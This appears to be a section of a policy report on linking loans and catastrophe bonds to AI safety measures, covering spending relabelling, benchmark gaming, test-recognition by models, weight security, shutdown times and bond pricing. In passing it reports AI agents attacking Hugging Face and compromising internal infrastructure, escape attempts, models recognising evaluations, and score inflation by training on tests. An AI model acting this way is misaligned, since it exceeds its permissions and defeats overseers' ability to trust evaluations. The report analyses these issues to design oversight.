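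Running safeguards is a separate expense from research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that checking the company's riskiest internal work for misbehaviour adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, monitoring would add the equivalent of 5% of the total.

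A lender might reasonably want to reward monitoring, but the cost of monitoring rises with the amount of risky work. A developer that ran twice as many dangerous experiments under the same monitoring would report twice the safety spending, while one that invented a cheaper monitor that caught misbehaviour just as well would report less.

### Reaching 10% without moving a dollar

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on research, of which $150 million, or 3%, goes to a team that everyone agrees does safety work. The developer signs the $1 billion loan from the first section, which sets a target of 10% of research spending for safety. Its finance department then goes through the existing projects.

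| Project | Yearly cost | Reason for calling it safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original safety team | $150 million | Already counted |
| Reducing factual errors | $120 million | Reliability |
| Training on human feedback | $100 million | Alignment |
| Protecting weights and networks | $80 million | Security |
| Privacy and abuse filters | $50 million | Preventing misuse |
| **Total** | **$500 million** | **10% of research spending** |

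A company can meet a target for safety research spending by relabelling existing research as safety research, without changing what any researcher works on. An auditor would find that every amount was correct, and the relabelling is hard to challenge because the reason given for each change is defensible.

The developer also has a financial incentive to relabel other spending as safety research. Meeting the target is worth $1 million a year, which is more than enough to pay accountants for the few weeks that relabelling would take. Raising genuine safety research to 10% would cost another $350 million, far more than the $40 million a year that even a 400-basis-point difference would be worth.

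The company could also keep its safety figure the same and reduce its reported research budget. If it reclassified $3.5 billion of model training from "research" to "product development", the research budget would fall to $1.5 billion, and the original $150 million would be 10% of it.

A target in dollars avoids this trick, but rapid growth can make it too easy to meet. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.808 billion in the same period of 2026. A safety budget that kept pace would have more than quadrupled. A loan with a target of doubling that budget would have rewarded the company even though safety spending had fallen by more than half relative to compute and infrastructure expense.

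### Relabelling under research tax breaks

Governments have for decades paid companies to spend more on research, so there is evidence on how companies respond. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), by Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, studies the closest parallel to a loan target, a programme that cut a qualifying company's income tax rate from 25% to 15%. Among other conditions, small companies had to spend at least 6% of sales on research and development (R&D), medium-sized ones 4% and large ones 3%.

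Tax records showed companies clustering just above these thresholds. To find out whether these companies were doing more research, the economists looked at their administrative expenses, which include R&D in Chinese accounts. Companies just above a threshold reported unusually low spending on the other administrative items, which suggests that they had reported ordinary costs as R&D. Using a model of the companies' choices, the economists estimated that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled spending.

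So most of the reported research was real. In the invented example above, relabelling makes up 70% of the reported safety spending, and a real borrower might relabel less. But the Chinese companies had to satisfy a tax authority, and R&D has a longer accounting history than AI safety. The tax cut was also worth more, at $100 million a year for a company with $1 billion of taxable profit, which is enough to pay for a good deal of real research. A loan that saves a developer $1 million a year gives it less reason to cheat, but also almost no reason to do the research.

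The study also found that a threshold works better than a tax credit where relabelling is common. This finding is relevant to *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) for a 25% tax credit on AI safety and security research. Its eight categories of qualifying work include data privacy, bias and human-AI collaboration, and every project in the table above would fit at least one of the eight. However, the proposal requires companies to publish their findings, subject to security redactions, a requirement that would exclude some ordinary product work.

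ARI also requires spending to exceed the previous year's. This stops a company from relabelling the same project twice, but it penalizes steady spending. A developer that spent $100 million every year would not qualify after the first year, while one that alternated between $50 million and $150 million would qualify every second year. Yearly loan targets should therefore use a fixed baseline or an average over several years.

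### Effort as a stand-in for results

Despite all this, spending meets some of the KPI tests better than the other candidates do. Management sets the budget, so the result doesn't depend on events outside the borrower's control. An auditor can trace the money. The figure is available every year and doesn't swing at random the way a count of two incidents does. Measuring spending may also be the only way to reward research whose benefits are years away. A five-year loan could end before anyone knew whether a new method of controlling advanced AI had worked, and the developer would get no credit for the research under a measure based on results.

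Spending on safety research measures only effort. A hundred researchers on a fruitless project cost more than ten who solve the problem, and a developer that rewards spending will get more of it, whether or not the research succeeds. Rewarding one visible activity can also draw attention away from others that matter as much.

Some of the most expensive safety decisions hardly appear in a safety budget. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay probably cost far more than the Superalignment team did in a year, but it would not have counted toward a target set in dollars of safety spending. A target for safety's share of compute would have reflected the delay slightly, because total compute use would have fallen.

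### Outside grants and logged compute

The simplest fix is to apply the definition to past spending as well. Before signing, the developer would restate its last three years of spending under the same rules, and an auditor would check the result. In the relabelling example, last year's safety share would also have been about 10%, and the lenders would see that nothing had changed. The contract should require the same restatement whenever a project later moves into the safety category.

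Grants to outside researchers are harder to fake because the money leaves the company. An auditor can check the developer's bank records against the recipients', and a university is unlikely to spend a safety grant on making the developer's chatbot more popular. The contract would need to exclude free use of the developer's own models, because the developer could count that use at full price even though it costs less to provide. The contract would also have to specify which donations count. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme in the third quarter of 2026. If any of the matching donations went to AI safety groups, the company could argue that it had already met its target.

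But outside groups that receive grants often lack access to the newest models, where the dangers are greatest, and may hesitate to criticise a developer whose money they depend on. An independent committee could choose the recipients, but the developer would still decide what access they got.

A fixed allocation of computing power keeps the work close to those models. To avoid the problems of 2023, the contract could require the developer to give a named safety team at least 5% of the chip-hours it uses for research each quarter, on chips as new as those its other researchers get. The developer would send the lenders the usage logs within 30 days, with a list of all the team's requests that managers refused. The tools to keep such logs probably exist already. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026.

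On those terms, lenders to OpenAI could have seen a shortage as early as autumn 2023, when the first quarterly report would have arrived. The public learned of it in May 2024, when Leike posted about it and Kahn reported the details. Kahn's sources disagree about how bad the shortage was at first, which the list of refused requests would have shown.

Logs show which team ran a job, but not whether the job was safety research. A reviewer could pick 50 jobs at random each quarter, giving large jobs a higher chance of selection, and ask the researchers what each was for. If product work took up 20% of the allocation, the chance of missing it entirely would be about 1 in 70,000. If it took up 5%, the chance would be about 8%, but a lender could tolerate that much product work. The reviewer would need to know the field, because reinforcement learning from human feedback would be as hard to classify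 here as in a budget.

The safety team might also run pointless experiments just to reach 5%. The contract could discourage this by counting compute that the team could have used on request, whether or not it did. The developer would then be tempted to keep the team too small to request much, so the contract should also set a minimum number of safety staff.

Even this version would not make a reluctant developer fund safety research. If research compute cost $5 billion a year, 5% of it would cost $250 million, while the developer would gain only $1 million from the loan. Such a loan would suit a developer that already intended to provide the compute and wanted to make it harder for its managers to take it back quietly when a product launch was short of chips.

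## Test results on models and security as the measure

A lender who distrusts budget figures could look at test results for the developer's models and security systems. Outsiders can run many of the tests, and a finance department can't change the results by relabelling projects. But a developer can raise some scores without making anything safer, and others rise automatically as models become more capable.

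### What testers would record

| Measure | Result | Who could run the test | Would a repeat agree? | Can lenders compare two developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to misuse | Share of harmful requests refused, or hours experts need to get past the safeguards | Outside testers | Closely for a fixed list of attacks, loosely for human attackers | Only with the same attacks, effort and access |
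| Dishonest or harmful behaviour | Share of test cases in which the model lies, cheats or does harm | Anyone with access to the model | Closely, if settings and grading stay the same | On a shared benchmark, if neither model treats the test as a test |
| Protection of weights | Whether hired attackers can steal a decoy file | A security firm | Poorly | Rarely |
| Time to stop a job | Seconds from the order to the last output | The developer, with a reviewer watching | Very closely | Only if both clocks start and stop at the same events |

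Testers usually measure resistance to misuse by sending a model harmful requests, disguised with jailbreaks, and counting how often it refuses. HarmBench, for example, is a public list of 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this list to test models against 1,405 human-written jailbreak templates and two methods that generate jailbreaks automatically.

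Another tester could repeat that experiment almost exactly, but its 410 requests are only a sample of what a criminal might ask. If a model resists 90% of them, the share of similar requests it would resist could plausibly be from 87% to 93%, so a developer could meet a target of 92% by luck.

A fixed list also goes out of date as attackers find new methods. Human experts can invent new attacks, and a tester can record how many hours they take to find one that works. That figure depends heavily on the experts, so lenders could compare two developers only if the same team attacked both, with the same time and access. The contract has to specify whether the experts attack the model alone or the finished product, whose separate filters may block requests that the model would answer.

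Tests of dishonest or harmful behaviour put a model in situations where it could lie, cheat or break a rule, and count how often it does. The rates are easy to reproduce, but they depend on how the tester designs the tasks, as with the Opus 5.5 escape attempts. A lower rate on easier tasks would not show that one developer's model was safer than another's.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

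In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
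3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if they are opposite.

They turned every safety score around where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
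| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

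For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as the two maths scores do with each other. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and computing power. They warned that a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

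A loan that used such a benchmark would pay the developer for what it would do anyway. Suppose the $1 billion loan from the first section had a target of five more points on TruthfulQA. The developer's next model would probably score higher because it was more capable, and the developer would save $500,000 for releasing a product it already planned to sell. The loan would add no safety, so the target would fail the rule that it must improve on business as usual.

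Even the choice of formula can cause this problem. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and a common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simple version, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores far better because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error. A lender could easily pick the wrong measure because both are called measures of calibration.

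Jailbreak resistance looks better by this standard. More capable models in the study were slightly worse at it, so a developer that improved its score probably did so deliberately. Safety on WMDP has a strongly negative correlation with capability, so a developer could meet a target by releasing a weaker model as well as by removing dangerous knowledge, and the target would become harder to meet every time its models improved. Few borrowers would agree to such a target for five years without an adjustment for capability.

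Lenders could adjust for capability by paying only for the part of a safety score that it doesn't explain. For example, one extra point of capability might usually go with three extra points on a safety benchmark. If the borrower's new model is four points more capable, lenders would then expect a 12-point gain on the benchmark and reward only a larger gain. They would need results from enough comparable models to estimate this relationship, and would have to update the estimate as models changed.

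The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 70B, are long obsolete, so nobody should copy these correlations into a contract now. The study also compared many companies' models at roughly one time, whereas a loan follows one company over several years. The method is still useful, and a lender could apply it to current models before signing. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

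Some of the same researchers published MASK in 2025, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, so a model can be wrong and still count as honest. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty. A test like this is a better candidate for a KPI than TruthfulQA, though a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything useful.

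### Training towards a known test

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them or on close copies. The model then learns to refuse those requests but may still help with harmful ones that aren't in the test.

The developer can also improve its score without training on the test. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs them all through the same 500 questions. The results will vary by chance, and the best version will typically fail on about 3.5%. The developer can release that version and report a failure rate almost a third below the true one, but the model would still fail on about 5% of 500 new questions.

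A sealed test, whose questions only the tester knows, prevents both tricks if the developer gets only one attempt. The test is hard to keep sealed, because the tester normally has to send the questions to a model running on the developer's computers, which can record them. The contract could forbid the developer to keep or use those records, but lenders would struggle to check whether it complied. Writing new questions every year is safer.

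Rotating the questions makes it harder to keep the method consistent. If a model fails on 4% of one test and 6% of the next, it may have become less safe, or the second test may have been harder. Over a five-year loan, the testers will also want to add new kinds of attack, which will make the tests differ more.

Lenders can reduce the problem by running one old model on every new test. Suppose the borrower's model at signing fails on 8% of the questions, and the target is to halve that to 4%. In the third year the testers write harder questions, and the old model fails on 12% of them. The equivalent target is then 6%. The developer would have to keep the old model available and unchanged for the whole loan, but doing so is cheap. But the comparison becomes unreliable if the old model fails nearly every question or the new questions involve abilities it never had.

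### Models that recognise a test

New questions don't help if a model can detect a test and changes its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

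The researchers asked the models directly, so the figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they act on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which changing a model's awareness of the test shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Another experiment, on models whose weights are public, found small effects at most. A model might behave better because it recognises a test, or worse because it can tell that its actions have no real consequences.

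This uncertainty can leave a lender's KPI without a result. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Under the audit terms suggested earlier, that would count as an opinion of "impossible to judge", and the developer's interest rate would rise. The step-up makes sense when a developer withholds access, but it would be unfair to one that had cooperated fully. In such a case, a contract could instead suspend the discount and leave the margin unchanged.

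Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores next to safety results. A lender could make this a condition and give less weight to tests that models identify easily. But recognition scores would themselves make a poor KPI. Which model produced the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and could change which model ranked first. Two careful testers could therefore rank the same developers differently.

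### Security of the weights

Of the candidate indicators, protection of the model's weights is closest to a lender's own interest. A thief who copied the weights could sell access to the same model at a lower price or give it to a competitor, and the developer would lose some of the revenue it needs to repay the loan. A banker with no opinion about AI safety would still want to prevent that, and security would easily pass the LMA's test that an indicator be core to the business.

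The developer already has a commercial reason to protect its weights, so part of any improvement would happen without the loan. But a theft may harm the developer much less than it harms everyone else if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons. An old model might be worth little to the developer and still be dangerous. The target should therefore require more security than the developer needs to protect its revenue. It might cover retired models, for example, or require defences against a state intelligence service when the developer would otherwise plan only for criminals.

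Security tests now need to cover attacks by the developer's own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. They were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability. A security exercise that started only from the public internet would miss this kind of attack.

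A direct test would be to place a decoy file in the same storage as the weights and pay a security firm to try to steal it. It is easy to tell whether the firm succeeded, but a failed attempt shows only that one team failed in the time it had. If a capable attacker would succeed in 20% of attempts, four independent attempts would all fail 41% of the time. The firm would need 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 10%, and serious exercises take weeks.

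Comparing two developers would require giving the same attackers the same amount of time and the same starting access at both companies. Neither developer would want the details to become public, since a report of a successful theft would show other attackers how to do it. For this measure, a private loan works better than a bond because the banks could receive the full result and publish only whether the borrower met the target.

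A lender could also use simpler figures that an auditor could check every quarter, such as the number of people who can copy the weights or the share of critical flaws fixed within seven days. But these figures describe precautions, and a company could meet every target and still lose its weights through a route nobody had listed.

A small search in early December 2026 found no performance-linked loan with a cybersecurity KPI, though some may exist. Even a computing company may choose an environmental measure. Euromoney's *Banks support innovative sustainability-linked loan for Sopra Steria* describes a €1.1 billion credit line for a French digital services company, with greenhouse gas emissions across the company's supply chain as the only KPI. An AI developer that wanted a security KPI would probably have to negotiate one without a standard template.

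### The time to stop a job

Stop time is the easiest of these measures to define in seconds. The 35-second system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 connects every job that runs a model on its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The company designed the system to keep working when others fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an earlier rule from August, under which OpenAI stops a flagged process if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both rules apply, a model could keep running for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert. The widely quoted 35 seconds would be less than 2% of that time, and the total would also include the delay before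 the alert.

A contract that rewarded only faster stops would pay OpenAI for cutting the stop time from 35 seconds to 20, which would rarely matter. Shortening the 30 minutes would matter more, but setting a target for it could push staff to dismiss alerts quickly. Lenders could avoid this by counting an alert as resolved only when the job stops or a second reviewer agrees the alert was false.

Once a stop takes less than a minute, reliability matters more than speed. In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed altogether. The 24 unannounced drills a year suggested earlier would be a weak test of reliability, because a system that fails one time in nine would still have about a 6% chance of passing all of them. To show with 95% confidence that its system fails less than 1% of the time, a developer would need 299 successful drills in a row. That is feasible if the reviewer stops small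 jobs chosen at random, though large jobs spread over many computers may be harder to stop and need separate drills.

The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and it covers research infrastructure rather than the products customers use. Before comparing it with another company's figure, a lender would need to know whether each company measured its slowest job or a typical one, and whether it measured until the model's output ended or until the model's last action ended. These times can differ because a command the model has sent to an outside computer may keep running after the model stops.

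### Machine-checked proofs

For some software, a developer can replace testing with proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. A proof can cover every input up to a stated size, whereas this kind of testing covers only the inputs tried.

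These proofs are very hard to fake. A separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so a lender's expert could rerun the check without trusting Anthropic or Claude. None of the other measures offers that much certainty.

The guarantees are also narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points at which a test program feeds data into the libraries. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish normally without a crash or a memory error, but they could still give wrong answers or leak a password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a checked proof establishes only what its authors wrote into the model and the specification. Their employer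 sells verification services, but the point is standard in the field.

A developer could therefore game a KPI that counted proofs, even if each proof was genuine, by choosing simple libraries and undemanding properties. Counting lines of proof would be worse. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) works out at nearly 1.5 million lines per library, and a target in lines would reward Claude for writing longer proofs than necessary. The number of proofs would also rise as models became more capable, so the developer would again receive a discount for progress it was making anyway.

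Proofs would be more useful to a lender if the contract named in advance the software and the property to be proved. The obvious choice is the code that keeps experimental models inside their test environments, or the code that shuts them down. The developer might have to prove that no message from a model can leave the test environment except through one monitored channel. An independent expert would need to approve the specification before work began and again after any major change. A proof about the code would still not prevent an employee from connecting the test environment to the wrong network.

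## Proposed AI catastrophe bonds whose price depends on safety

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens, so the return they demand depends on how likely they think the disaster is. Investors therefore set the price of the risk, whereas a lender who ties a loan's interest rate to a safety measure has to decide how many basis points the measure is worth. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that AI incidents on a societal scale might prompt a market in catastrophe bonds. Two proposals published in 2026 describe how these bonds could reward safer developers.

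### Where the money goes

The company that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV). Investors buy bonds from the SPV, which keeps their money in safe assets such as US government debt. The sponsor pays the SPV a regular premium, which the SPV passes on to the investors along with the assets' earnings. If the event described in the contract (the trigger) happens, some or all of the investors' money pays for the harm. Otherwise, they get it back when the bonds mature, typically after three to five years.

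A 2023 bond covers the insurer Axis against systemic cyber shocks for two years. Its investors earn 9.75% a year on top of the return from the Treasury fund that holds their money, according to Insurance Journal (2023). At that rate, $100 million of cover would cost $9.75 million a year.

| | Loan to a developer | Catastrophe bond sponsored by a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the money goes | To the developer, which spends it | Into safe assets held by the SPV |
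| What the developer pays for | The use of the money | Cover against a defined disaster |
| How investors lose | The developer fails to repay | The trigger event happens |
| After a disaster | The developer still owes the debt | The investors' money pays for harm |

A catastrophe bond transfers risk, so it could not pay for a data centre. A borrower with a safety-linked loan pays more if it misses its safety target, whereas investors in a catastrophe bond cover part of the bill if the developer sponsoring it causes a disaster. This protection tempts the developer to be careless, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The bond can counter it only if the premium falls when the developer becomes safer.

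Investors held $65.6 billion in catastrophe bonds at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026). Most of these bonds cover natural disasters, but investors sometimes accept man-made risks. The first bond to cover terrorism in the United States came almost 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave the insurer AXA XL only $67.5 million of protection (Evans, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US*, 2026).

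### A premium tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index

The January 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers would have each developer pay a coupon equal to a base rate plus a floating surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a new Catastrophic Risk Index, based on an independent assessment of the developer's safety practices and operational controls. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits. They might buy the cover voluntarily because they already face lawsuits over harm from chatbots, or regulators could require it as a condition of a licence.

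The proposal estimates the price in three steps:

1. Investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. If a payout always took everything, this would mean a 2% chance of a payout each year.
2. They want far more than 2%, because the estimate is uncertain and the risk is new. The proposal multiplies the expected loss by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 and adds the expected loss itself. The coupon is therefore 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10% to 14% a year.
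3. Five developers pay about $10 million a year each, $50 million in total. At 14% this supports $357 million of cover, and at 10% it supports $500 million. The proposal rounds this to between $350 million and $500 million.

The second step seems to count the expected loss twice. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, and Artemis also published the proposal's pricing data. Under that definition, the coupon would be 8% to 12%, and the same premiums would support $417 million to $625 million.

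The 2% matters much more, and it is a guess. The table below keeps the proposal's formula and its $50 million of premiums.

| Expected loss per year | Coupon | Cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 4% | 20% to 28% | $179 million to $250 million |

Investors would be slow to correct their estimates of the payout chance from experience. If an investor thinks annual chances of 1% and 4% are equally plausible, ten years without a payout would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 58%, and AI systems would have changed greatly by then.

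The bonds would also provide little cover. SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so all five developers' bonds together would pay for at most half the damage from the smallest such disaster. According to the proposal, its estimate is a floor, and mandates and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The proposal does not specify the size of the safety surcharge. If the safest developer paid 10% and the least safe 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. That is four times what meeting the target is worth on the $1 billion loan in the first section, even though the principal is a tenth as large. But the proposal's range reflects uncertainty about what investors would charge, not differences between developers, so the actual surcharge could be much smaller.

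### Four ways to trigger a payout

The AI Frontiers proposal compares three kinds of trigger and suggests a combination. The last column of the table applies each trigger to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness | The July attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damages awarded by a court | Accurate | Victims and investors may wait years | No payout until a court awards damages |
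| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set limit (a "parametric" trigger) | Fast | The event may not match the harm | Payout soon after someone confirmed the access, if it exceeded the limit |
| Total AI losses across the industry | No dispute over which company was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures | Payout only if the industry's losses had reached the threshold |
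| Measurable event first, court second | Secures the money early | Victims still wait for the ruling | Money in escrow early, payout after a ruling |

A parametric trigger creates basis risk, the risk that the payout differs from the actual loss. For example, a trigger based on unauthorised access could lead to a payout of $100 million after a harmless intrusion but no payout after a disaster in which the AI never left its own network.

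Readers of AI Frontiers raised harder cases in the comments. An AI might hold money through a human accomplice, or several developers' models might act together. A person might release a biological weapon obtained with an AI's help. Each trigger still needs a rule for how much of the harm to attribute to AI. Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry.

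One advantage of catastrophe bonds over loans that charge for incidents is that sponsors have a reason to report a possible trigger event, since the report could release money to pay the victims. A sponsor might exaggerate, so someone independent would have to confirm the event. The incentive to report is weaker for near misses, which release no money and could raise the next premium.

### The AI risk bond model

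*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026, Cambridge University Press) focuses on present-day AI. It proposes bonds that would compensate victims of "rogue" behaviour, defined as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or materially misleading outcomes. Examples include a model that exploits a loophole in its task and one that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters.

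Their argument rests on a small mathematical model of what investors would charge. It has five main quantities:

- **Z** is the impact of the AI system. Positive values are good and negative values are harmful.
- **μ** is the average impact that investors expect.
- **s** is the spread of their beliefs around that average. A large s means they find the system unpredictable.
- **τ** is the trigger, a negative number. If Z is at or below τ, investors lose everything.
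- **R** is what a dollar in the bond pays back if the trigger doesn't fire. A dollar in a safe asset pays back **r**.

The model assumes that investors' beliefs follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution. The chance of a payout is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Investors dislike risk, and a number a measures how strongly. A safe dollar gives them a satisfaction of 1 − e^(−ar). The bond gives them 1 − e^(−aR) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. If the bond were the better deal, investors would buy it until its return fell, and if it were worse they would sell. In equilibrium the two are therefore equal:

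(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Solving for the required return gives

R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (e^(−ar) − p)].

This has a solution only if p is below e^(−ar). Otherwise, the developer is trying to pass on so much risk that no return would attract investors.

Papyshev and colleagues derive two propositions. First, R falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less if investors expect its system to do more good. Second, R rises with s whenever the trigger lies below the expected impact. In that case, a developer can also pay less by making its system easier to understand, because investors then consider very bad outcomes less likely. If investors already expected an impact worse than the trigger, greater certainty would raise the price, but the researchers think such a system would probably face a ban or boycott.

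In this invented example of the formula, a is 1 and the safe asset pays 4%, so r is 1.04. The units of impact are arbitrary.

| | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Required return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Better expected impact | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| More predictable system | 2 | 2.4 | −10 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Trigger that is harder to reach | 2 | 3 | −13 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

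The researchers want to encourage the first two changes. The third saves the developer exactly as much without making anything safer. The trigger is fixed in both propositions, but the developer chooses it under the proposal.

According to the paper, the results do not depend on the logistic curve. However, the incentive does require investors' beliefs to follow the system's real safety, since μ and s describe only what investors think. The second proposition holds μ constant when a developer discloses more. In practice, disclosure can reveal bad news, and a developer that knows its system is less safe than investors believe might save money by not disclosing this. The model also assumes a competitive market in which no issuer can influence prices, which is doubtful if there are only about five issuers.

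Another difficulty is that investors in the model set R only once, when they buy. If the developer became careless a month later, the bond's market price might fall, but the developer would pay more only when it sold its next bond. The floating surcharge in the AI Frontiers proposal would handle this better.

### Triggers written by the issuer

Papyshev and colleagues would let developers write their own triggers. They argue that if developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, no regulator or scholar can list every bad outcome in advance, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Writing the triggers would also force developers to explain which failures they consider possible, and investors and auditors could then judge the explanation.

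They expect investors to demand a higher return, or refuse to buy, if a trigger is too lenient, narrow or vague. This is plausible for a vague trigger, because investors could not tell when they would lose their money. But for a narrow trigger it contradicts their own model, in which investors lose money when the trigger fires and so should welcome one that almost never does. A narrow trigger would instead hurt the victims, who take no part in setting the price.

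The researchers also expect auditors to give a weak trigger a poor rating, which would lead investors to charge more. But the rating would be poor because payouts were unlikely, and an investor who understood this would see a bargain. The rating would work only if many investors followed it mechanically or regulators set a minimum standard for triggers.

The cyber bond market gives some idea of what investors like. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* summarises the view of Man Group, an investment manager, that existing cyber bonds should withstand the turbulence caused by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. One reason is their high attachment points, meaning that losses must be very large before investors pay anything. That reassures investors, but a bond barely affected by new AI hacking tools also gives little warning about them.

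### Auditors paid by the issuer

Investors in AI risk bonds would rely on auditors to rate each system. The developer would pay for the audit, as companies pay credit rating agencies today. The article proposes several safeguards for the auditors' independence:

- A neutral third party assigns auditors to developers in rotation from an approved pool.
- Auditors may not sell consulting to the developers they rate, accept success fees or hide their sources of funding.
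- An oversight board has other experts recheck a random sample of reports, and penalises auditors for bias or incompetence.
- Auditors use published, reproducible methods and keep records of their work.

Rotation and rechecking are the most valuable of these because they do not depend on the auditor's honesty. But with rotation, each new auditor would have to learn a developer's systems from the beginning, and few people can do this.

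It is less clear what the auditors would certify. The researchers say auditors cannot predict unforeseeable events and should certify only that a developer manages its risks by the best current methods. But in their design the auditor also evaluates μ and s, which together amount to a forecast of the system's impact. An auditor who finds excellent procedures still doesn't know whether the chance of disaster is 0.7% or 1.8%, and in the example above that difference changes the return by 2.2 percentage points.

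### Prices without an index or loss data

The Catastrophic Risk Index does not yet exist. The AI Frontiers proposal suggests that an industry consortium or a standards authority could build it by combining the work of METR, Apollo Research, the UK's AI safety institute and AVERI. Existing grades and reviews are not yet close to providing a number that could set a bond's coupon. Under the proposal, the first bonds would be small and custom-made while the methods mature. That is realistic, but without a working index those bonds would lack a safety surcharge, the feature most relevant to this report.

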